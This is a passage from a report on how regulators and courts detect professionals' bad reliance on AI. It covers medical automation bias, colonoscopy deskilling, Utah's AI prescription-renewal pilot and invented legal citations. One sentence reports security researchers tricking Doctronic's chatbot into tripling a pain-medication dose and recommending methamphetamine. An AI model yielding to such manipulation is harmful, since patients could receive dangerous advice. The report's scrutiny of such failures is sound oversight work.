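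The amount of harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected their own mistakes in 29. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI in that trial was wrong in just 120 observations, so about a tenth of its errors led to harm.

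Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. An overseer who reads the professional's conclusion before forming a view may therefore be swayed by it even if nobody has used AI.

### Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4%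 of 648.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and each period lasted only three months. A change in the mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the fall, although the fall remained after statistical adjustment. The researchers called the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. They also pointed out that randomised trials would overstate the benefit of AI if doctors in the unassisted arms had already lost some skill.

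van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggested that doctors might be redirecting their attention. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths may concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall. They thought this could be safe if hospitals measured performance with and without AI separately and scheduled regular practice without it.

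A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The main measure was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's change between the two periods without AI was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics.

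The Norwegian trial was prospective and lasted much longer, but it doesn't settle the question. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase. The studies also measured different things, since the Polish figure includes adenomas smaller than 5 mm. A modest loss of skill among experienced doctors would fall within both studies' margins of error.

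For oversight, it matters whether doctors who lose skill miss the same growths. A second doctor could still catch many of the errors if each doctor misses a different random few, but would be little help if doctors with the same habits all stop noticing the flat growths that the AI handles worst. Neither study tested whether doctors miss the same growths.

### When the regulator uses AI too

Regulators facing a surge in complaints, such as the SRA, have an obvious reason to want AI. They could use it to sort complaints, summarise case documents or draft decisions. Mistakes at each stage have different consequences.

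Sorting complaints is probably a regulator's riskiest use of AI, because people may never look at a complaint that the AI has ranked as trivial. Patients often don't know which facts matter. Someone might write three pages about a rude receptionist and mention in passing that the doctor never followed up a blood test. If the model gives that complaint low priority, it overlooks the same test the doctor did, and the regulator closes the case before any panel sees it.

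An AI summary can also undo some of the benefit of having people with different backgrounds review a case. If Britain's medical and lay case examiners both work from the same summary and it leaves out the blood test, both will probably miss it. They would be more likely to notice it if each read the documents separately.

When an AI model writes a draft, a person at least reads it, but they see its conclusion before reaching their own. The experiments on automation bias suggest that they will sometimes accept that conclusion when they shouldn't. They may also find it quicker to approve a fluent draft than to write reasons for disagreeing.

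CLEAR's principles require human responsibility, which is the main published safeguard. It has the same weakness for regulators as for professionals, because a conscientious official can approve a mistake without noticing it. It would help more if someone read a random sample of the complaints the AI ranked as trivial, without seeing the ranking.

### The case for letting AI check

The strongest evidence that AI can improve a professional check comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with double reading, and did 44% less reading.

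The trial could also detect errors that the radiologists and the AI shared, because some cancers that screening misses are diagnosed before the next screening round, regardless of how the original scan was read. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So replacing some of the human reading with AI did not appear to make screening miss more cancers. Few regulators get such clear evidence of whether they were right to close a case.

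A strong model may also provide knowledge that a professional's peers lack. In a trial with 50 doctors, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult written cases, while doctors scored 74% with ordinary resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests reviewers can form their own view before consulting the AI and still benefit from it.

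A model catches the most errors when the professional hasn't already used it. Suppose a doctor has asked the model about a case and corrected every mistake it pointed out. The remaining mistakes are mostly ones the model missed or introduced. If a medical board then checks the case with the same model, it will catch a much smaller share of the mistakes than it did in trials with doctors who had worked without it.

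The other advantage of AI is that it can read every file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator is responsible for 10,000 files, of which 100 contain a serious error. Its staff can read 200 files and notice 80% of the errors in them. If they choose files at random, they will find one or two errors. Suppose instead that an AI reads every file first. It misses 60 of the 100 errors because it makes the same mistakes as the professionals, and it wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 files. It therefore flags 535 files, 40 of which contain a serious error. If the staff read 200 of those, they will find about 12 errors.

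Even a checker with serious blind spots can therefore be several times better than a small random sample. The advantage would be smaller for regulators that already choose riskier files, as audit inspectors do. It would also shrink if staff trusted the AI's reasons for flagging a file instead of judging the file themselves.

Under random sampling, each of the 60 errors that the AI can't detect was in a file that staff had a 2% chance of reading. If staff read only the files that the AI flags, they will never read the ones containing these errors, and the regulator's own figures will give it no reason to suspect that the errors exist.

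## Can medical regulators tell when a doctor has relied on AI badly?

In 2026 a disciplinary tribunal in Amsterdam gave a doctor a warning, the lightest penalty in Dutch medical discipline, for failing to check AI-generated text properly. In 2024 she had worked as a freelance medical adviser for a company in the personal injury business, writing advice for use in injury claims rather than treating patients. According to van den Elsen's *Arts krijgt waarschuwing van tuchtcollege voor onzorgvuldig AI-gebruik* (2026), the company complained to the tribunal that her advice contained medical errors and that she had misused AI.

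The tribunal examined ten anonymised files in which the doctor had given advice. It repeatedly found factual errors, careless accounts of the medical documents and conclusions without enough support. She admitted using OpenAI's technology to draft and edit her advice, and said she had not always checked the output well enough. She had used it to turn notes into prose, explain medical terms and edit long passages, and sometimes to combine summaries into a first account of how a patient's condition had developed. She couldn't rule out having entered details that identified a patient, and the tribunal held that she had breached medical confidentiality.

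The tribunal also criticised the company for giving the doctor too little guidance, even though it knew she had only four months' experience as a medical adviser when she started there. The company, which brought the complaint, is now suing her for €380,000, with a hearing scheduled for 8 December 2026. Its large financial interest in showing that her work was bad gave it a reason to go through her files closely. Ten files are enough to reveal a pattern, but not to establish how often she made mistakes, especially if the company chose them.

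The errors alone would not have proved that she used AI, because people also misread medical records and draw unsupported conclusions without it. Her admission made it much easier to establish how she had worked, but a regulator can't count on an admission.

### Could a patient or an inspector have found the errors?

An injured person knows their own medical history, so they might notice that a summary lists the wrong operation. In 2024 the same tribunal, the Regionaal Tuchtcollege voor de Gezondheidszorg Amsterdam, decided a complaint from a man badly hurt in a road accident, who disputed the medical advice a doctor had written for the other side's insurer. But a patient normally sees only their own file, where a mistake may look like a single slip, while the company could compare many files by the same doctor.

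Some patients can't see the advice that a hospital's insurer gets about their treatment. Letselschademagazine (2023) describes a woman who learned that an insurer had consulted an outside specialist about her treatment. The specialist refused to show her his advice. She complained, but the regional and appeal tribunals both accepted his refusal because a party facing a claim may prepare its defence in private.

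An inspector could probably have found the same errors by comparing the doctor's advice with the underlying medical records. The Dutch health inspectorate can also file complaints itself, as it did against a family doctor in a case later heard by the national appeal tribunal (Centraal Tuchtcollege voor de Gezondheidszorg, 2020). Choosing whose work to inspect is harder, because AI use is too common to narrow the search much. Nearly two-thirds of Dutch care professionals use AI, according to a survey commissioned by the medical technology company Philips and reported in Hart van Nederland's *AI steeds vaker gebruikt in zorg* (2026). Of those users, 30% use it for warnings about dangerous drug combinations and more than a quarter use it to suggest diagnoses. Nearly half of family practices use AI-supported tools, according to van Aartsen's *Huisartsen zetten meer AI in, chatbots nog niet populair*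 (2026).

The *Gids Tuchtrecht in de zorg* (2025) explains that Dutch tribunals combine lawyers with members of the doctor's own profession, who know its standards and can imagine the circumstances of the case. This mix suited these ten files because a doctor can tell when advice misdescribes a medical record. It would have been less suitable if the AI had repeated a mistaken belief that most doctors share.

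Public cases of doctors relying on AI badly seem to be scarce. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported few examples in Britain of legal consequences from AI use in health and social care, and no case law on who is liable. This could be because doctors rarely rely on AI badly, or because regulators don't recognise the cases they have. In an August 2026 talk to American regulators, *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a lawyer at the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) asked whether their complaints process would identify an AI-related complaint if one arrived the next day. A complaint that mentions only a doctor's poor notes will be counted as a record-keeping case, even if bad use of AI was the cause.

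### What is left in the record?

In an invented case, a patient tells her family doctor that she is tired and, in passing, that her chest feels tight when she climbs stairs. An AI scribe, which listens to the visit and drafts the note, leaves out the chest symptom. The doctor asks a chatbot what might explain the tiredness, orders a blood test for anaemia and signs the note. Two months later the patient has a heart attack and files a complaint.

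The investigator asks for the patient's file and finds a clear, sensible note about a tired patient. The investigator would need other material to work out what happened.

| Trace | What it could show | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the visit | Whether the patient mentioned her chest | The scribe's supplier, if it kept the audio |
| AI draft of the note | Whether the AI left out the symptom or the doctor deleted it | The supplier or the practice |
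| Times of edits and signature | How long the doctor had the draft before signing | The practice's record system |
| Chatbot conversation | What the doctor asked and what the chatbot answered | The doctor, if it was a personal account |
| Signed note | What the doctor finally recorded | The patient's file |

The signed note is the only one of these the investigator can expect to find in the patient's file. As the FSMB lawyer pointed out, a note drafted by AI still carries the professional's signature. Without the draft, the investigator can't tell whether the doctor failed to notice an AI error, failed to listen, or heard the symptom and thought it trivial. The patient may remember mentioning her chest, but the investigator would have to weigh her memory against the note.

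Even good logs have limits. If a doctor signed a two-page note five seconds after it appeared, she can't have read it carefully. But if she signed it after five minutes, she may have read it or been doing something else. And if she used a chatbot on her own phone, the practice may have no record of it.

Organisations sometimes have good reasons to delete these traces. In an article on Mondaq, a law firm recommends that hospitals routinely erase AI recordings of medical staff meetings within 30 days. The advice doesn't cover visits with patients, but a practice that applied the same rule to them, perhaps to protect patients' privacy, would have erased the recording a month before this patient's heart attack.

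False claims that an AI adds to a record are easier to catch than facts it leaves out. In a scenario Smith and colleagues used at a workshop, an AI summary includes a false claim that a man called Kai has had suicidal thoughts. His social worker, short of time, skims the transcript for a couple of minutes and pastes the summary into the official record. The false claim triggers an urgent mental health assessment, which distresses Kai and makes him realise something is wrong. If Kai really had talked about suicide and the AI had left it out, there would have been no assessment and probably no complaint.

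### A British workshop on who is responsible

Britain's Professional Standards Authority commissioned the workshop and ran it online with the University of Bristol on 27 February 2026. Seventeen service users, 16 people from regulators and five others took part. The organisers didn't include professionals who use AI, because another government project was consulting them.

Participants mostly thought that regulators should help professionals apply existing standards to AI instead of inventing new ones. One group compared AI notes to dictation, where whoever dictates a note has always been responsible for checking the typed version. The comparison is reasonable for AI scribes but works less well for diagnosis, because a doctor who asks an AI for a diagnosis may not know the right answer in the way they know what they dictated.

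Several participants also asked how professionals would know that the AI was wrong. One suggested that people shouldn't use AI until they are better than it, which would rule out many of the uses where AI helps most.

They also worried that employers would push staff to use AI to save time, then fill that time with more patients. Smith and colleagues warn that professionals could become "moral crumple zones", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who absorb the blame when a system they barely control fails. In a version of this problem, the Amsterdam tribunal criticised the company for poor guidance but still held the doctor responsible.

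Smith and colleagues suggest duties that regulators could spell out, such as confirming that the tool is approved for the intended use, following the instructions, checking that the output is plausible and reporting errors. These duties would help an investigator identify obvious carelessness. But Kai's summary was plausible, so a social worker could have checked it and still submitted it. The only way to find the error was to compare the summary with what Kai had said.

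The workshop collected opinions from 38 people and didn't test whether regulators can detect bad reliance on AI. The discussion produced no clear method for deciding who is responsible when AI causes harm. Smith and colleagues expect legislation and court decisions to provide one.

### What American medical boards are doing

In May 2026 the FSMB formed a group to draft recommendations for state boards, especially on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. According to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, the group will examine patient safety, standards of care, documentation and consent, as well as companies that sell AI care directly to patients. In its 2024 policy, the federation had already told boards to review their legal definitions of medical practice so that they could oversee those who provide care, "human or otherwise", JD Supra reported.

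Many boards have only begun to think about AI. In the August talk, the FSMB lawyer described a review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards, which found that 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023, and most of those were still learning about it. New Mexico has a standing subcommittee on AI, and North Dakota has bought an AI tool to help with its investigations. The FSMB has built a tool that summarises incoming complaints and flags priorities, and several boards are testing another that helps draft reports of disciplinary orders.

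A medical board can overlook a serious complaint if a triage tool gives it low priority, even if, as the lawyer said, such tools are used only in the work before a licensing decision.

Boards may also find it harder to judge how well a doctor can practice without AI. The FSMB lawyer noted that OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, began offering accredited continuing education in July 2026. Doctors could then use the same tool to treat patients and to show that they are keeping up to date.

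In December 2026 the FSMB called for tighter oversight of AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) described this as a push for standards like those that apply to doctors. The federation can't impose them, because state boards license and discipline doctors. According to the August talk, a report is due to go to the federation's House of Delegates in April 2027.

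### The dispute over prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than most states in letting AI do work normally done by doctors. In January 2026, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy began a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A licensed clinician must have first prescribed the drug, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that waives some state rules for a company testing AI under its supervision. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls the pilot a significant departure from the usual state controls on medical practice.

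Utah wants to reduce clinicians' workload, help patients continue treatment without gaps and widen access to care, according to Cabrera (2026), in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*. A doctor reviews every decision in the pilot's first phase, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board sent a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board argued that a clinician has to reassess the patient at each renewal to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) quotes the board's warning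 that without that contact, patients might stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

The state refused the next day. It said practising specialists had reviewed the safety plan before launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. It also said the system was "operating safely at the standard of care", as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

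Security researchers had already tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. Axios notes that Utah's version has some separate safeguards, so the same attack might not work on a real renewal. The attack is still a good reason for someone other than the company and the state office to test the system.

The advocacy group Public Citizen supported the board in a letter to Utah in May. In July, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations urged the FSMB to have state boards oppose AI renewals until someone had reviewed their safety and legality. They argued that much of the published evidence came from simulations and the companies themselves. They also warned that a doctor's review could become a rubber stamp, and that some pilots drop it after an initial set of cases.

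An initial set of reviewed renewals can easily be too small to reveal dangerous mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000 and doctors review the first 500. Even perfect reviewers would have about a 61% chance of finding none, because those 500 would contain none. Doctors may also miss mistakes if they see the AI's decision before making their own.

The board's argument also has a weakness. It compares the AI with a clinician who carefully reassesses the patient at every renewal, but doctors and their staff approve many renewals without seeing the patient. It would be fairer to compare the AI with those ordinary renewals, and to count the patients who run out of medicine while they wait.

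### Was the board protecting patients or doctors?

Both readings have some support. Doctors held nine of the Utah Medical Board's 14 seats in June 2026, and physician assistants held three, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). If AI can renew prescriptions, it may later be allowed to start them, and the board's members could lose work to it. The US Supreme Court worried about this kind of conflict of interest when it ruled against North Carolina's dental board in the teeth-whitening case.

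The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, has taken a position that also fits the market reading. In June 2026 it adopted policies that treat AI as what it called an assistive tool for doctors, not an autonomous decision-maker. The policies also call for regulations requiring doctors to lead any use of AI in health care, according to Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Such a rule would preserve a role for doctors even where an AI worked better alone.

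However, protecting doctors' income would be an odd reason to object over renewals, since many are unpaid paperwork and the state was offering to take some of it away. Public Citizen is also an unlikely ally of medical boards, since it ranks them by how rarely they discipline doctors. Some of its co-signers represent health workers, but others represent patients and homeless people. The board also offered to work with the state on safe ways to use AI.

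The AMA's position has also become more flexible in one respect. Under its October 2026 framework for AI agents, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce reported in *AMA* (2026). This suggests a way to tell the motives apart. If a good trial showed that AI renewals were at least as safe as ordinary ones, a board concerned about patients should drop much of its opposition, while one concerned about the market would look for another objection.

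The state also has a stake, because the office that judged the pilot safe had signed the agreement with Doctronic and so was assessing its own decision. Concern for patients explains the board's letter at least as well as self-interest does, but an outside evaluator would be a better judge of the pilot than either the board or the office.

According to slides from the State of Utah, a new work group will review proposed uses of AI and advise the medical board, but there is no standard way to report near misses or injuries and no defined route for the board to review a system. Other states will face the same questions. By June 2026, according to the FSMB lawyer, Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also passed laws allowing supervised tests of health care AI, and seven more states were considering them.

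### Between the medical board and the device regulator

Medical boards regulate doctors, while agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's MHRA regulate medical products. When a doctor uses AI, an error can start in the product and reach the patient through the doctor's decision.

A board can question the doctor, but the FSMB lawyer said that its power over the company that made the tool depends on the state's statute, and it may have none. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, argues that boards will need to investigate the software and its training data as well as the doctor's part in the harm. A board that can't make the company hand over that information will tend to focus on the doctor. One regulator at the British workshop expected to do so because it usually wouldn't be able to pursue the developer.

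A device regulator can examine a product's test results and approve it for a particular use. But it doesn't normally see whether a hurried doctor read the output or used the tool on a patient it wasn't designed for. In another workshop scenario, a student nurse puts an AI monitor designed for adults on a four-year-old who has fainted. The monitor treats the child's slow heartbeat as normal because it would be for an adult. The monitor is working as designed, and the nurse doesn't know that it can misread a child.

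Some tools may escape device regulation. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc's AI agent, which adjusts insulin doses within limits set by a clinician. Doctronic's renewals, by contrast, began under an agreement with a state office. Public Citizen cites legal scholars who think such systems probably count as medical devices that need federal review, and Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. The general-purpose AI that the Amsterdam doctor used to write her advice is even further from what device regulators usually review.

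Some people have suggested licensing AI systems as if they were clinicians, which would give medical boards direct power over them. The AMA rejected that idea in November 2026, in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, and Washington's medical commission is drafting a similar policy. Refusing to license AI avoids pretending that software has a doctor's duties, but it leaves boards with no licence to suspend when the software fails, so they would still depend on device regulators to withdraw a faulty tool.

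Device regulators in turn depend on reports from users. A workshop participant said that when a professional disagrees with an AI's output, someone should record it and tell the manufacturer, who can then look for a pattern. This works only if the professional disagrees. In the workshop's first scenario, a woman with dark skin gets an AI assessment that a new patch on her arm is of low concern, and a clinician looks at the image and agrees, but the patch turns out to be melanoma. An audit later finds that the developers had trained the AI mostly on images of lighter skin.

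If ten doctors in ten states each missed a melanoma after agreeing with the same AI tool, ten boards might each investigate one doctor. The manufacturer might have no reports of a problem, because all ten doctors had accepted the tool's answer.

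## Do courts and bar regulators catch lawyers' AI errors?

Courts often catch one kind of AI error, the citation of a case that doesn't exist. The opposing side gains by showing that an argument cites a fake case, and checking takes little skill. Someone looking up the citation will find a different case or none, and doesn't have to judge the lawyer's reasoning or work out which tool the lawyer used.

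Checking citations depends on a published record of judgments, and some countries have better records than others. In England the National Archives publishes judgments online for free, and Canada has a free national database. American records are less complete. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that the main free collection has gaps and that page numbers for many cases are available only through expensive commercial services.

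### From filing to referral in Ayinde v Haringey

In August 2024 Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man with serious kidney disease, took the London Borough of Haringey to the High Court for failing to house him. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had to house him while it reviewed its decision, although the statute only allowed it to do so.

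The council missed the court's deadlines and filed no defence. In October a deputy judge let the case proceed and ordered temporary housing. Nobody seems to have questioned the citations until February 2025, more than five months after the barrister drafted the claim, when a new employee at the council asked for copies of the cases (Ritchie, 2025, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*).

The council's solicitor searched for the cases, then told the law centre representing Ayinde that they didn't exist. The law centre's reply, drafted by the barrister, dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The council asked the court to make Ayinde's lawyers pay the costs they had caused. On 3 April Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. He also required a referral to their regulators, the Bar Standards Board and the SRA.

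The case, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), then went to two senior judges in the High Court who deal with lawyers' duties to the court. They concluded that the barrister had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either could be contempt of court. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board and referred the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

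Neither court established that AI had produced the cases. They did not need to, because citing a fake case is misconduct whatever its source. The citations could easily have escaped scrutiny. The parties had settled the housing dispute by the April hearing, and the judge examined the citations because the council wanted its costs.

### How many cases, and who found them?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models.

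That may be right, but Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement up to late 2025. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25% of the citations from early models were wrong, compared with 1.2% from the best model of mid-2024 and 6.6% from GPT-5.1. Newer models may have done better. The most recent quarterly figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

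Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate collection by the British barrister Matthew Lee, covers 100 confirmed or suspected incidents. It provisionally classes 64 as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear.

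None of these counts shows how often the opponent found the error and how often the court did. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports only that opponents often point out invented cases and judges sometimes discover them. The table lists six cases with a record of who noticed the error. It draws on the English judgments, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court* and Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026).

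| Case | Who noticed | Who had missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ayinde v Haringey (England) | The council's new employee | Ayinde's solicitors and, apparently, the first judge |
| Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank (England) | The court, whose assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 cases didn't exist | The claimant's solicitor, who had relied on his client's research |
| Leiske v. Kidd (Delaware) | The opposing side | The lawyer who filed the brief |
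| Nuvola v. Wright (Minnesota) | The judge, after a hearing | The opposing lawyer, who hadn't read the cases |
| Landberg v. City of New York | The appeal judges | Lawyers for two opposing parties |
| Withers v. City of Aberdeen (Mississippi) | The judge | Both sides, which had each filed invented citations |

These cases aren't a representative sample, because cases in which the opponent missed the error are more interesting to write about. But they do show that opponents with a motive to look for errors don't always do so. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a lawyer will read a case that is critical to the other side's argument, but briefs also cite many cases for points that nobody disputes, and looking those up costs the client money. In *Landberg*, the city's lawyer said she had concentrated on a different issue.

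Judges have begun to push lawyers to check their opponents' citations more. The judge in *Nuvola* said her court shouldn't be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases. According to Xira, a California appeals court in *Noland v. Land of the Free* spent hours searching for invented authorities and refused to award the opposing side its legal fees.

Charlotin's count can't show how many invented citations go unnoticed because, as *AI Hallucination Cases* explains, the database covers only decisions that discuss the problem. It leaves out fake citations that nobody looked up and those that a lawyer quietly withdrew after a call from the other side. MPR News (2025) reported that in July 2025 Charlotin suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than the database held. In the interview with Robert, Charlotin said there weren't that many cases, all things considered. Both remarks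 could be fair, given how many documents people file in court.

Better records of who found each error would make it possible to estimate roughly how many were missed. Suppose opponents and judges checked the same filings separately, and opponents found 60 invented citations, judges found 50, and 30 were on both lists. The judges found half of the opponents' 60, which suggests that they find about half of all invented citations, so their 50 implies a total of about 100. Together the two groups found 80, so about 20 were missed. This estimate would be too low if opponents and judges tend to check the same citations, as they probably do. In practice, judges often learn of the problem from the opponent, so nobody has two separate lists.

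### When the court makes the error

In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The orders misquoted state law, named people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders* reports that lawyers pointed out the errors.

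One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity as a drafting aid. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT without permission, FedScoop reported. Both judges said the drafts had gone onto the public docket before the usual reviews. Neals then put his ban on AI drafting in writing and required several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second reviewer and printed copies of every case cited.

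Printed copies of cited decisions are a good safeguard against invented citations if they come from a legal database. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known American case, the court ordered lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited, and they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented.

The judges gave these explanations in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. He also asked them to put the original orders back on the docket, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Restoring the orders would let outsiders see what had gone wrong. The federal courts had already set up an AI task force, which issued interim guidance in July 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance*. Broadband Breakfast's *As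 Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* reported that the guidance urged judges to confirm any use of AI and disclose it where appropriate.

The parties were well placed to catch these mistakes, because defendants know what they said and who is in their case. If an AI draft had the right names but misread the law in a plausible way, it would have looked like an ordinary decision that one side disliked. The losing side could have appealed, but it would have had no particular reason to suspect AI.

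Judges' use of AI is already common. In a survey cited by Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, more than 60% of 112 federal judges said they used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. Courts have set different limits:

- **New York.** A judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. The state courts' interim policy treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal research and writing, and all staff must take AI training.
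- **England and Wales.** Judges must check AI output before relying on it. Their guidance, as the High Court summarised it in *Ayinde*, calls AI a poor way to find new information that the judge can't verify independently.
- **Canada.** The Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) promised that it would not use AI to make judgments or orders without first consulting the public. The court also undertook to make its judges and law clerks aware that they need to verify AI output.

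The Canadian promise is the most useful to outsiders because it gives the public a say before the court changes how it decides cases. But a party usually can't tell whether a judge has followed any of these rules. People noticed the American orders because the errors were obvious, and a more careful intern might have broken the same ban without being caught.

### Court sanctions and bar discipline

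Courts can act quickly because the false citation is in front of them. American courts mostly impose fairly small penalties. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a financial penalty or fee award, and the median was $3,000. The largest was about $110,000. In 2026 some courts also imposed non-financial penalties. In June a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have imposed a lighter penalty if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

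Bar regulators can take away a lawyer's right to practise, but they appear to impose sanctions much less often than courts do. Only 116 of the 587 entries, or 20%, record any professional sanction. The true share could be higher, because a regulator may discipline a lawyer privately or long after the court's decision. In an early case from 2023, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with all but 90 days on probation. The lawyer had found the fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern.

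British courts put more weight on referral. The High Court said in *Ayinde* that public criticism alone would rarely be enough, and that courts should usually refer lawyers to the regulator for citing false cases. But few cases have reached the final stage of discipline. Only one of the 100 entries in Lee's collection comes from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. The SRA has 42 reports of possible AI misuse, more than twice the 18 entries that Lee classes as involving lawyers. Published decisions therefore probably leave out many reported incidents, although some of the 42 reports may turn out to be unfounded.

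A reprimand in court doesn't always lead to a referral, even for experienced lawyers. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" (guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*).

Regulators can also investigate questions that a court can't easily settle. In *Ayinde*, the High Court wanted the Bar Standards Board to consider whether the barrister had told the truth, how her list of cases came to be deleted and whether her chambers had supervised her properly. A week after the April hearing, another barrister standing in for her found more invented cases in her written arguments for a different court. The judge there accepted assurances from her and her chambers and did not refer her, but a regulator that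 receives reports of both incidents can see that the errors were repeated.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 American cases involving such filings up to October 2025 and found five lawyers who appeared more than once. Courts criticised one of them four times in 30 days. About 90% of the law firms in those cases were small or had only one lawyer. Larger firms may make fewer of these mistakes, or have more people to catch them before filing.

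Proposed rules focus on citation errors, which courts already find easiest to prove. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations, quotations and descriptions of what courts decided. These rules would make the duty clearer, but lawyers already had to check their work, and courts have punished lawyers for these errors without needing a new rule.

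### Real citations and missing arguments

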